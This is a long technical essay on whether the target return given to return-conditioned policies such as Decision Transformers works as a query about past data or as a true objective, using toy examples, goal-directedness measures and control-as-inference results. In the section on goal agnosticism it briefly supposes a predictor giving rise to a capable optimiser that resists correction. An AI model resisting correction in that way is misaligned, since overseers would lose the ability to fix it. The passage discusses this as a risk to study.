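In this invented case, the network is worse than the players it learned from at getting the result the user requested. This does not contradict Russo's guarantee, which applies only when the state includes everything the players acted on. But it means that a high value of $P(R \mid s,a)$ may have little to do with what the action would cause.

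A network that sees its own earlier actions can compound the error. The Decision Transformer takes past actions as inputs, and during training those actions came from the players in the data. Ortega and colleagues simulate the effect with a machain that has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which lever is best pulls it 60% of the time. An imitator starts without this knowledge and, at each of 20 pulls, predicts what the expert would do next given everything so far. If the imitator treats its own pulls as the expert's, it takes a random early pull as evidence of which lever is best and tends to repeat it. In two of the three runs shown, it settled mostly on a wrong lever. When it used only the payouts as evidence, all three runs moved towards the best lever. Three runs are too few to measure the effect, but its cause is built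 into the calculation.

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested for the error in a trained transformer. Their game is a padlock with 15 switches, which opens when the switches match a code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game and the last five vary. The recorded experts always know the whole code, so they never have to try again after setting the last switch. The network can learn the ten fixed digits but has to guess the other five, so it should predict that many of its attempts will fail.

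Douglas and colleagues found that the network's predicted probability that the lock would open did not match the true probability. The mismatch was 1.39 on a standard measure where zero means perfect agreement. They then trained the network further on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures, and the mismatch fell to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. So the additional training improved the network's predictions about its own actions much more than it improved the actions.

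### Openings that weaker players spoil

Douglas and colleagues also describe a failure, predictor-policy incoherence, that doesn't depend on hidden information. It comes from the later moves mixed into $P(R \mid s,a)$.

In a hypothetical game, two openings, A and B, are equally common in the data. Opening A always wins if the player finds the right follow-up and never wins otherwise, but only 10% of the recorded players find it. Opening B wins 40% of the time for anyone. The network receives a request to win.

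At the first move, the weight of A is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ and the weight of B is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.20$. The network therefore opens with A in $0.05/0.25$, or 20%, of games. Every recorded player who opened with A and won found the right follow-up, so the network always plays it after opening with A. Its overall chance of winning is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.52$.

This is about twice the recorded players' 25%, but only about half of what the network could achieve, because opening A followed by the network's own next move wins every time. The network avoids A because the recorded players tended to follow it with a bad move, although the network would not. A planner that aimed to win would have to take its own later moves into account, whereas conditioning on a win bases the choice of opening only on what the recorded players did.

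The example simplifies a card game from Douglas and colleagues' paper. A player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses. If the recorded players choose at random, only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. A network conditioned on winning therefore starts with a diamond one time in three. It would win two games in three, although choosing three diamonds would win every game.

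*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) develops the idea further. It describes the fault as an inability to anticipate one's own future actions and stresses that better prediction does not fix it, because a more accurate network would only reproduce the 20% more precisely. The commenter on *On Goal-Models* makes the same point less formally, saying that a Decision Transformer does not reliably choose the action most likely to lead to the requested outcome, and that its choices depend heavily on implicit predictions of how someone will choose later.

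Weak later play can affect the first move even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task in which the better first action leads to a state where the recorded players take the rewarding action only 10% of the time. The worse first action leads to a state with half the reward per step, where they take the rewarding action 50% of the time. For any target that both routes can plausibly reach, conditioning favours the worse route. Because the environment is deterministic, conditioning still reaches the target, but it misses the higher total available on the better route. Only a target too high for the worse route would produce the better choice, and the episodes that could teach the network to respond to such a target are extremely rare. For a 20-step task, the expected number of episodes needed is on the order of ten billion.

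Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses and had it play an opponent that moves at random. They counted a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Conditioning on victory raised the network's average score from 0.57 to 0.71 when it moved first, and from 0.33 to 0.62 when it moved second. They then trained it on 10,000 of its own games, twice over, which raised the scores to 0.83 and 0.68.

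The improvement from further training fits their account. If the network avoided strong moves because the players in the data would have followed them badly, then training on games with better follow-ups should make it choose those moves more often. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The version without a request also improved when it moved first, from 0.57 to 0.77, so some of the gain may come simply from training on better games. For moving first, the researchers' measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. They had predicted that incoherence would vanish only in the limit of endless retraining.

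The two openings show what such retraining does in the ideal case. If the network's own games replace the original data, 20% of them open with A and all of those win. Conditioning the new data on a win gives A a weight of 0.20 and B a weight of $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, so the next network opens with A in 38% of games, and the one after that in 61%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, every episode has a fixed maximum length and the original players tried every action at least occasionally. The user asks for a win in every round, and the rules of the game stay the same. The network plays A more often because the players in the data have become better at following it up.

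## What an input must do to count as an objective

Bayes' rule gives the query reading an exact form. The objective reading needs an equally exact form before anyone can test it. Otherwise, "selecting actions for their consequences" could describe almost any behaviour that turns out well.

### A formula for the objective reading

A target of 3 can express several aims. A user might want a return of exactly 3, a return of at least 3, or one as close to 3 as possible. To fix the aim, let $u_R(G)$ be the value of getting a return-to-go of $G$ when the target is $R$. If the aim is exactly 3, this value is 1 when $G = 3$ and 0 otherwise. The worth of an action is the average value of what it leads to:

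$$V_R(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[u_R(G)\mid s,\mathrm{do}(a)\right]$$

The average is calculated on the assumption that the network makes the later choices too. If the input counts as an objective, the network takes the action with the highest $V_R$, or at least gives higher probabilities to actions with higher $V_R$.

This formula has no factor for how often the recorded players took an action, so it does not penalize rare actions. The $\mathrm{do}$ removes the influence of any information that the players had and the network lacks. The network makes the later choices itself, so weak follow-up play in the recordings does not count against a strong opening.

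In the gambling task with a target of 1, the safe action is therefore worth 1, and the gamble is worth 0.5 because it returns 1 half the time. Any policy that follows the formula, even weakly, gambles in fewer than half of its episodes. But when gambles make up 90% of the data, the perfectly trained network gambles in 82% of its episodes.

A system can also choose good actions by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. No other size would reduce the flow more, but reducing the flow is not the rock's aim. Similarly, the corridor lookup table's entries under 5 are the best possible actions for a return of 5, but the table may not have that return as its objective. The formula describes only which actions a system takes, so calling the input an objective adds a claim about why the system takes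 them.

### What separates an aim from an accident

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number. They suppose a goal $U$, work out how a system with that goal would act at each level of competence, and compare the best of these predictions with a guess that all actions are equally likely:

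$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log \pi_\kappa(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the observed policy, $\pi_\kappa$ is the predicted policy at competence $\kappa$, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, because each predicted policy is as random as its level of success allows. In the paper's example, a mouse moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal of getting cheese has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

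MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss target returns, but they note that the goal of an agent that takes instructions has to depend on the instruction as well as the outcome. We can see why in the corridor. Suppose a user enters 5 and 3 equally often. If the supposed goal depends only on the return, it can't predict the first action better than chance, and the score is at most 1.39. If it can also depend on the target, the goal "get the return the user requested" predicts all three actions perfectly, and the score is 2.08, the maximum for three choices between two actions. Both the return-conditioned policy and the lookup table are as goal-directed here as any system could be.

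The gambling task gives a less favorable result. For the goal of returning exactly 1, a perfectly trained network scores 0.49 if 10% of the data are gambles, 0.06 if half are, and 0.22 if 90% are. The last score is higher than the middle one because the score increases with predictability in either direction, and a network that reliably takes the worse action is predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative for a policy that does worse than random choice, which would change the 0.22 to −0.22. The request and the payoffs are the same in all three cases, so the same input can look like an objective, a nearly irrelevant input, or something to avoid, depending on the share of gambles in the data.

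The measure covers only the situations the policy encounters. Its designers acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well in those situations just because it happens to coincide with something else. They suggest that changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They illustrate this with another mouse, standing on ice between two squares. It goes where it intends 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so heading right gets it with a probability of $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse will start heading left. The rock, by contrast, would stay the same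 size if the pipe became wider.

Their method also separates aims from means. The mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse would stop adapting to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. For a variable to count as an aim, the adaptation must also disappear when the system's actions stop having any effect.

A trained policy with fixed weights generally fails this test. Kenton and colleagues conclude this about policies from ordinary reinforcement learning, which would act differently only after retraining in a changed environment. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces. The same reasoning applies to a return-conditioned policy. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of gambles and safe choices, and the gamble's chance of paying 1 then drops from 50% to 10%. The trained network still gambles a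 third of the time. If it is retrained on new recordings of the same players, it gambles $0.1/(1+0.1)$, or 9%, of the time. If the choice had no effect on the return, the formula would give the players' own frequencies, whatever the payoffs. So the network together with its data collection and training adapts in the required way, although it never becomes the perfect optimiser that Kenton and colleagues assume in proving that their method finds the right agents.

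The phrase "in general" allows for exceptions. A network that takes its history as an input can adapt within an episode without changing its weights. Ortega and colleagues' simulated imitator did this when it treated only the payouts as evidence.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Flint that bears directly on swapping inputs. Flint suggests that the part of a system we can redirect is a clue to where the agent is. They reply that intervening on almost any variable changes which outcomes are likely, so it's unclear how redirectability could pick out the decisions. The argument from exchanging the target return has the same weakness. Kenton and colleagues' own method also has a weakness, because it relies on someone classifying certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". MacDermott and colleagues show that the method gives opposite answers for two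 descriptions of essentially the same situation, one with such variables and one without.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, start from what goals do in people and animals. A goal controls rational behaviour. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon will train, eat well and turn up at the starting line. Goals can also override behaviour that isn't rational, which distinguishes them from habits. They combine with other goals and with new knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury will increase the distance of practice runs gradually, and will begin to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Psychologists use the combination with new knowledge to tell goals from habits. They train a rat to find water in a maze, move the water, and observe whether the rat soon stops going to the old place.

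Abel and Ho do not apply this to return-conditioned policies either, and they state that the two properties are not necessary and sufficient conditions. But we can still compare such a policy with them. A target return steers behaviour towards the requested result, though unreliably, but it does not combine freely with new knowledge. In the demonstration with the nearby prize and the locked treasure, swapping the two rewards after training would not change the network's first moves, which is the pattern of a habit. A target return also does not combine with other aims, because the user can enter only one number.

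Running the network on two targets and averaging the results would not reliably produce the right behavior for the combined goal. Abel and Ho describe a rat whose goal is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one on the way, and another whose goal is the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging their best routes could send a rat straight to the big cheese without reaching either small one, whereas a rat with the combined goal would make a detour for each.

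The three accounts therefore give different results for the same network with the same weights. It can get a perfect score on the predictive measure in the corridor, it generally fails the test of adaptation, and it has the first of Abel and Ho's two properties much more clearly than the second. Much of the disagreement is over whether a goal must be evident in behaviour when circumstances change. If the request only needs to predict behaviour in familiar conditions, a lookup table can have a goal. But the argument about separable goals was meant to show that a network's goal is separate from its knowledge, and only a change in that knowledge can reveal whether the goal stays the same while the means change.

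### Working criteria

The accounts suggest four things to look for:

1. The input stands for a result. Changing it changes what the actions bring about across many situations, even when this takes different actions in each.
2. Consequences determine the choice. An action becomes more probable because it would help bring about the result, regardless of how common it was in the recordings.
3. New facts change the means. When the system receives information that a route no longer leads to the result, it takes another route to the same result, without needing new demonstrations.
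4. The input combines with other aims. The system can pursue the result while also respecting a limit or seeking something else.

The first requirement concerns the result, not the number that represents it. Abel and Ho point out that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it expresses. If a developer multiplied every recorded return by 100 before training, a target of 500 would represent the same result that a target of 5 represents now.

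The second and third criteria matter most. A mouse that cared only about cheese would still have an objective, so an inability to combine aims is weak evidence against having one. To test the third criterion fairly, an experiment must supply the new fact in a form that the network can use. The mouse on the ice needs a chance to learn that the cheese has moved, and we can't expect a network to act on a fact that never reaches its inputs.

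### Four cases

Applying the criteria to some more familiar inputs shows how they come apart.

| Input | Stands for a result | Consequences determine the choice | New facts change the means | Combines with other aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat's set point | Yes | Only through its design | No | No |
| Chess program's strength setting | No | Not for the setting | No | No |
| Question to a librarian about past winners | Yes | No | Only with new records | Where the records allow |
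| Place named to a policy trained to reach it | Yes | In training, perhaps also in use | Depends on the training | Only if trained to |

A thermostat brings a room to its set point in all sorts of weather, and it runs the heater for longer if someone opens a window. But if an electrician rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat keeps it running in a cold room and the room gets colder. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its designers is, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Without its correction for sign, the predictive measure of MacDermott and colleagues gives a thermostat that reliably drives the room away from 20 degrees as high a score as one that reliably brings it there.

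A chess program's strength setting greatly changes how it plays and also changes who wins, but the setting isn't the program's objective. At a low setting, the program might search fewer moves ahead or occasionally pick a poor move, but it doesn't choose these moves in order to play like a weak player. If its opponent blunders, it doesn't blunder back on purpose to keep the game even. Its search may well serve the same objective, winning, at every setting. In a different program, the number could stand for a result to be achieved, such as a rating of 1,200, which the program would maintain by monitoring its results and deliberately throwing away pieces.

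The two programs could have identical controls, and a low target return might work like the control in either one. It might make the network act as low scorers did, or it might make the network aim for a low score. If a lucky reward pushed the total above the target, only a network aiming for a low score would try to lower it.

The librarian is closest to the query reading. A reader asks what past winners of a cross-country race did, and the librarian checks the records and replies that most of them took the path over the bridge. The question mentions winning, but the librarian chooses the answer for its accuracy. If the bridge collapsed yesterday, the answer is still correct but useless to anyone who wants to win. The librarian's answer would change after next year's race, when the records include winners who took another route. A return-conditioned policy that changes only after training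 on new recordings is like the librarian, which is why the third criterion excludes new demonstrations. Kenton and colleagues' broader verdict on the training process does not support the objective reading, because the answer to a query also changes when the records do.

Readers can also combine conditions and ask the librarian what uninjured winners did, which the librarian can answer if the records include any. If every past winner got hurt, the librarian has nothing to report, but a coach who understood running might still devise a safe way to win. The difference between a query and an objective is therefore whether the system can find a course of action that satisfies both conditions when no example does, not whether it can take two conditions at once.

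The last case is a policy that receives the name of a place and, during training, a reward for reaching it. Unlike hindsight labelling, this training strengthens actions that lead to the named place more often than the alternatives do, so even a rare action can become the most common if it works better. In a version of the gambling task where the safe path always reaches the named place and the risky path does so half the time, successful training makes the policy take the safe path, no matter how often it tried the risky one at first.

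Consequences clearly determined what this policy learned, but it is less clear whether they determine its choices when it runs. If every training maze had the same layout, the policy might have memorised a route for each place, and a newly locked door would leave it stuck. If the doors varied and the policy could see them, it might take a detour, either because it works out where the detour leads or because it learned a rule for each pattern of doors. Similarly, the thermostat's designers had consequences in mind, but the rule they wrote doesn't depend on calculating them. An objective is more plausible in a system that was selected for a result than in the librarian, but that history doesn't establish that the system has one.

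### What has the objective

In ordinary speech, someone might say that 5 is the goal, that the network has the goal of scoring 5, or that the person running the program is trying to score 5. The first claim is about the input, the second is about the network, and the third is about the whole system of network, loop and user. The criteria can give a different answer for each.

A conditioning input such as a target return can at most specify an objective, not have one, because a number doesn't choose anything. Calling the input an objective therefore means that something else uses it as one.

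The argument about separable goals concerns the network. It has the objective only if the network itself favours actions for their consequences and changes those actions in light of new facts, whether or not the person who typed in the number wanted the result.

The user and the network together can meet the criteria even if the network alone doesn't. A user who requests 1 in the gambling task and sees a string of losses can pursue the same result by trying a different target, recording better play or replacing the network with another method. The same is true of the librarian and the reader. The reader wants to win, hears about the bridge, finds it gone and takes another path.

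The loop itself adds a little feedback. It subtracts each reward from the target, so when a reward doesn't arrive, more of the target remains, somewhat as a cold room leaves a gap between the temperature and the thermostat's set point. But the loop only updates the number, and the network still determines what happens next.

The whole system can be more goal-directed than the network, so its success is not always evidence about the network. Paster and colleagues reported the best score that any target return produced for each task. Someone had to compare the targets to find that score, so part of the selection for high returns happened outside the network. A network that only answers queries would also do better if its user tried many queries and kept the one with the best results.

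### A predictor without a goal of its own

Another view is that a predictor such as a language model has no goal of its own, whatever conditions a user puts on its predictions. *FAQ*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this view "goal agnosticism". A goal-agnostic system has no unconditional preferences about the outside world. If it is described as pursuing anything, the simplest description is that it prefers certain outputs for certain inputs. A random sample of its behaviour must also be extremely unlikely to include a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction.

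The post explicitly rejects the idea that such a system is an optimiser with a swappable goal. A predictor can play strong chess if a user sets up the context so that strong moves are the likely continuation. The post grants that the resulting player acts as if it had preferences about the board, but argues that the underlying predictor doesn't have them and would continue a different game differently.

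The argument for this depends on how training changes a predictor. A predictor might learn from games of chess and of antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affected its predictions about ordinary chess, those predictions would get worse, and training would weaken the preference in that context. Any preferences that remain must depend on the game. The more varied the players in the data, the fewer preferences they all share. Similarly, in the corridor, a network with a fixed desire for a return of 5 would predict three moves even when the label was 3, and training would correct this. But if every recording came from an expert who always scored 5, training would not correct it. The author accepts this limit and agrees that a predictor trained to imitate one specific person perfectly would not be goal-agnostic.

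In a discussion below the post, the author adds that the answer depends on where we "draw a box". A thermostat alone is goal-agnostic, if uninterestingly so, but a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not. By this standard, the network alone might have no goal, while the network with a target of 5 has one. The loop always supplies a target, so a return-conditioned policy in use always counts as having a goal.

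The best reply to goal agnosticism is that a system can lack any goal of its own and still treat its input as an objective. The corridor planner, for example, has no unconditional preferences about the world, because it prefers nothing until it has a target. Given one, it chooses actions for their consequences and adjusts them when its stored rules change. One commenter on *FAQ* proposed a similar design, a search through possible actions in which the user supplies the standard for judging outcomes. The author replied that a version of it could qualify as goal-agnostic, with some extra constraints. Showing that a network has no goal of its own therefore doesn't show that it treats the target as a query rather than an objective.

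Ruling out a planner inside the network would require showing that training works against the planning itself. The author considers the possibility that a predictor develops an internal optimiser that can easily be given different goals and uses it for many of its predictions. He or she strongly doubts that training would lead there, but offers no proof. In the corridor, training does not work against planning, because for a return of 5 or 3 the planner chooses exactly the actions in the recordings. In the gambling task it does, because a planner with a target of 1 would always take the safe action, while a third or more of the recorded episodes that returned 1 might be gambles, and training would penalise the planner for failing to predict them.

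## When conditioning on a result gives the same actions as optimising for it

In the gambling task, a planner and a perfectly trained return-conditioned network choose differently. But planning can also be written as a query about which actions were likely, given that the plan succeeded. If planning is nothing more than this query, the query reading and the objective reading may describe the same calculation.

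### Planning written as a query

The method is known as control as inference, and Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. He adds an imaginary variable $O_t$ to each step, which is 1 if the step was "optimal" and 0 otherwise. Its probability depends on the reward:

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If they aren't, we can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them. We then assume that every step was optimal and use Bayes' rule to find the probability of each complete course of events $\tau$:

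$$p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)\propto\Big[p(s_1)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The square brackets contain the probability that the environment produces these states in response to these actions. The last factor grows with the total reward. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the probability in the brackets is 1 for every possible course of events, so only the total reward matters.

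The corridor has eight action sequences. Moving three times returns 5, one other sequence returns 3, three return 2 and three return 1. Conditioning on success gives the best sequence a probability of 75%, which rises to 97% if we double all the rewards. As we scale the rewards up further, this probability approaches 100%. Levine shows that with smaller rewards, the method maximises the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are.

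To plan for a target return instead of the highest one, we can define success as a return equal to the target. With a target of 3, the only sequence that succeeds is three waits. A return-conditioned policy learns the same calculation, except that it starts from how often each action appears in the recordings, while Levine's method starts from equal probabilities for all actions.

He notes that this difference can be absorbed into the reward. A planner that receives an extra reward of $\log\beta(a\mid s)$ for each action will favour whatever the recorded players did often. A defender of the objective reading could then say that the network pursues the target and also favours the players' usual actions, but this isn't evidence that the network has an objective, because every possible policy can be described in the same way. For example, tossing a coin becomes the ideal plan if we reward each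 action with the logarithm of its probability under a coin toss. The extra reward is also for the actions themselves, whereas an input must stand for a result to count as an objective.

### Planning for good luck

The equivalence weakens when chance affects the results. Suppose a courier can take a road that always causes a one-hour delay, or a mountain pass that causes no delay half the time and a ten-hour delay when snow blocks it. The average delay on the pass is five hours, so the road is much better.

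Conditioning on success gives the road a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, and the pass a weight of $0.5\,e^{0}+0.5\,e^{-10}$, or 0.50. The courier therefore takes the pass 58% of the time. Worse snow would hardly change this. Even if the exponent for a blocked pass were $-1{,}000$ instead of $-10$, the pass's weight would still be 0.50, because nearly all of it comes from the 50% chance that the pass is clear.

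Assuming success changes the probabilities of the weather as well as those of the actions. The pass is open in 99.995% of the imagined successful trips over it. Levine explains that the method in effect lets the agent influence the environment, with a penalty for departing from the environment's true probabilities. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes the same bias towards chance events that bring about the goal.

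His correction is to hold the environment's dynamics fixed. Chance events keep their true probabilities, and only the policy may change. This replaces the value on the left with the one on the right:

$$r+\log\mathbb{E}\left[\exp V(s')\right]\quad\longrightarrow\quad r+\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and the expectation is over the possible next states. The pass now has a value of −5 and a weight of $e^{-5}$, so the courier takes it only 2% of the time. Like the $\mathrm{do}$ in the formula for the objective reading, the correction stops the choice of an action from counting as evidence of good luck.

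The corrected method is arguably still inference, because it finds the closest approximation to the distribution of successful trips that keeps the weather as it is. The exact distribution violates that constraint, so the corrected plan is a deliberately inaccurate description of what usually happened on successful trips. Training on recorded returns penalises this sort of inaccuracy.

So "planning is inference" can be true without making every inference a plan. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, point out that researchers use the phrase for several different calculations. One averages over all action sequences. Another finds the single most probable combination of actions and luck. A third fixes all the actions in advance, so the agent can't react to events. They show that planning differs from each of these when the environment is stochastic,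 and that the alternatives are adequate only when chance plays a small part. Planning maximises over policies:

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_\pi\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\exp(\lambda G)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the return and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the expression favours risk. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the expression becomes the ordinary expected return. At $\lambda=1$ the pass scores −0.69, which is better than the road's −1, but at $\lambda=0.1$ it scores −3.8, which is worse. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead applies Bayesian inference to whole policies, weighting each by its expected return. This averages out luck before the weighting, so one lucky run doesn't increase a policy's weight.

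### Three conditions for getting what was requested

With little or no chance involved, plain conditioning can be as good as planning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for a perfectly trained return-conditioned policy. They write $f(s)$ for the target that the policy receives in state $s$, $H$ for the number of steps, and $J$ for the policy's average return. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The guarantee has three conditions:

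- **Near-determinism:** in every state, each action has one normal reward and next state, and the chance of anything else is at most $\varepsilon$. The starting state may be random.
- **Coverage:** from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded episodes achieved the requested return.
- **Consistency:** the target falls by exactly the reward received, so $f(s)=f(s')+r$.

The average shortfall then satisfies

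$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)]-J\le\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

For 10 steps, a 0.1% chance of surprises and 10% coverage, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If coverage drops to 1%, the bound rises to 10.2, which is more than the possible 10 and so guarantees nothing. With no surprises, the bound is zero for any positive coverage. In that case, if the user requests the highest achievable return, the policy is optimal.

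Without near-determinism, a request can be impossible to fulfil reliably. Suppose a machine has one button, which gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise gives 0. The recordings include some wins, so a user can request 1, but the policy will average 0.01. Here both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ are 0.01, and the bound of 1.02 is close to the actual shortfall of 0.99. When there are several actions, as in the gambling task, chance can also lead the policy to choose a worse one. The example of the boxes with the prize and the frog also lacks near-determinism, because the state given to the network is the same wherever the prize is.

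If coverage is zero, Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and specifies no action. If it is merely small, the network has few examples to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this with a point moving around a plane that has a goal region in the middle. The data were 100 random walks that tended to drift towards the top right. They kept the walks and changed only how they scored them:

- A dense reward, which increased gradually towards the goal, let return-conditioned networks do well, though not as well as the best value-based method.
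- A sparse reward, which was 1 inside the goal and 0 elsewhere, made the task harder for them.
- A "ring of fire" reward added a penalty of −1 around the goal. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so good totals were very rare, and the networks failed to achieve positive returns.

Moving had the same physical effects in every version, so a system that had learned them from the walks could have planned a quick route through the ring.

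Consistency can fail even when the data are perfect. For example, suppose a robot always receives one coin and then chooses whether to take a second, and a user requests a total of 1. After the first coin, the program should lower the target to 0, and the robot should stop. If the program leaves the target at 1, the network receives a request for one more coin and takes it, so the total is 2. An observer might conclude that the network ignores the request, although the fault is in the program that updates the target.

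### The problem that imitating success solves

For environments with more chance, Russo offers a different connection between conditioning and optimisation. He shows that exact imitation of successful episodes solves a constrained improvement problem, even though nobody sets it up as one:

$$\max_\pi\sum_s d(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_s d^{+}(s)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta)\le\sum_s d^{+}(s)\,I(s)$$

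The left side sums the immediate advantages of the new policy. $A(s,a)$ is how much action $a$ raises the chance of success above the recorded players' average in that state, and $d(s)$ is how often they visited the state. The constraint limits how far the new policy can move from the players' policy $\beta$. The distance in each state is $\chi^2=\sum_a(\pi(a)-\beta(a))^2/\beta(a)$. $d^{+}(s)$ counts only visits in successful episodes.

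The limit depends on $I(s)$, which Russo calls action-influence. It measures how much the choice of action affects success, using the squared coefficient of variation introduced earlier. In every state, it equals both the distance the policy moves and the relative improvement from using the new policy to choose the action in that state and leaving later choices to the players.

We can check this on the machine with two levers, whose success rates of 0.495 and 0.505 give an action-influence of 0.0001. If a new policy pulls the better lever with probability $0.5+x$, its distance from the old one is $4x^2$. The constraint therefore limits $x$ to at most 0.005. The best permitted policy pulls the better lever 50.5% of the time and raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, exactly as conditioning does.

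The distance measure restricts rare actions especially tightly because it divides by how often the players took them. If they took an action once in 10,000 times, a limit of 1 lets the new policy take it about 1% of the time. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure in reinforcement learning, would allow about 16%.

This theorem is good evidence that imitating success improves a policy for a reason, but it solves a different problem from the one in the objective reading. The recordings determine the starting point, the permitted distance and the weight of each state. The advantages are also calculated as if the recorded players will make all the later choices, whereas a planner would account for its own later choices.

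### Repeating the update 230 times

Developers can repeat the procedure by collecting episodes from the new policy, keeping the successes and imitating those. For a single decision, Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give the policy after $k$ rounds in closed form. In our notation, with $p_a$ as the success rate of action $a$, it is

$$\pi_k(a)\propto\beta(a)\,p_a^{\,k}$$

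Each round therefore multiplies the odds of pulling the better lever by $0.505/0.495$, or about 1.02. To pull it 99% of the time, the policy needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes $\ln 99/\ln(0.505/0.495)\approx 229.7$ rounds. The table shows our own arithmetic from the formula:

| Rounds | Pulls of the better lever | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.000% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 50.005% |
| 50 | 73.1% | 50.23% |
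| 100 | 88.1% | 50.38% |
| 230 | 99.0% | 50.49% |

Someone who knew both success rates could choose the better lever immediately. Brun and Sun prove that repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy that uses only actions the original policy sometimes took, in a broad class of environments, including stochastic ones. They describe the convergence rates they can prove as slow compared with those of standard planning algorithms, but point out that small changes to the policy also keep learning stable.

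Both results assume one fixed definition of success. A return-conditioned network usually handles many different requests, and *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) proves that repetition can then make it worse. Suppose that action A produces a red ball 60% of the time and a blue one otherwise, and that action B has the opposite odds. A network that takes A when asked for red and B when asked for blue is already responding perfectly, and it fulfils 60% of requests.

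A developer now collects equal numbers of episodes with each request, labels each episode with the ball that appeared and trains the network again. This hindsight labelling discards the original requests, and the data contain A and B equally often. Of the episodes that produced red, 60% used A and 40% used B. The new network copies these proportions when asked for red, so its success rate falls to $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$ and stays there in further rounds.

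Eysenbach and colleagues separate the update into two steps. The first pools the episodes, which averages the policies for all the requests and may make them worse. The second conditions on each result, which improves the policies by reweighting actions according to how well they achieve that result. If the developer only collects episodes with requests for red, there is nothing to average, and exact updates lead to the best policy for red.

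### A threshold in place of the real aim

The proofs about success require a yes-or-no result, but many tasks have a range of returns. Russo describes a way to convert these returns into yes-or-no results. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a program can label an episode with a return of 0.6 as a success with 60% probability. The success rate then equals the average return, so raising the success rate also raises the average return.

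Developers more often choose a threshold and call every episode above it a success. This changes the aim from a high average to a high chance of passing the threshold. Suppose a steady action always returns 0.6, while a volatile one returns 1 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. Both are equally common in the data, so the average return is 0.5.

| What counts as success | Choice of the steady action | Average return |
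|---|---|---|
| Random label in proportion to the return | 60% | 0.52 |
| Return above 0.5 | 71% | 0.54 |
| Return above 0.8 | 0% | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.5 improves on the faithful labels because it distinguishes the two actions more sharply. A threshold of 0.8 also distinguishes them sharply, but in the wrong direction. Russo gives a formula for this trade-off in a single state:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the proxy}}{\text{gain with faithful labels}}=\sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}}\times\text{correlation}$$

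Here $\tilde I$ is the action-influence when success means passing the threshold. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the threshold and under the real aim. In our example, the ratio is about 2.1 at a threshold of 0.5 but −5 at 0.8. The same reversal caused the drop in his simulation with 100 actions.

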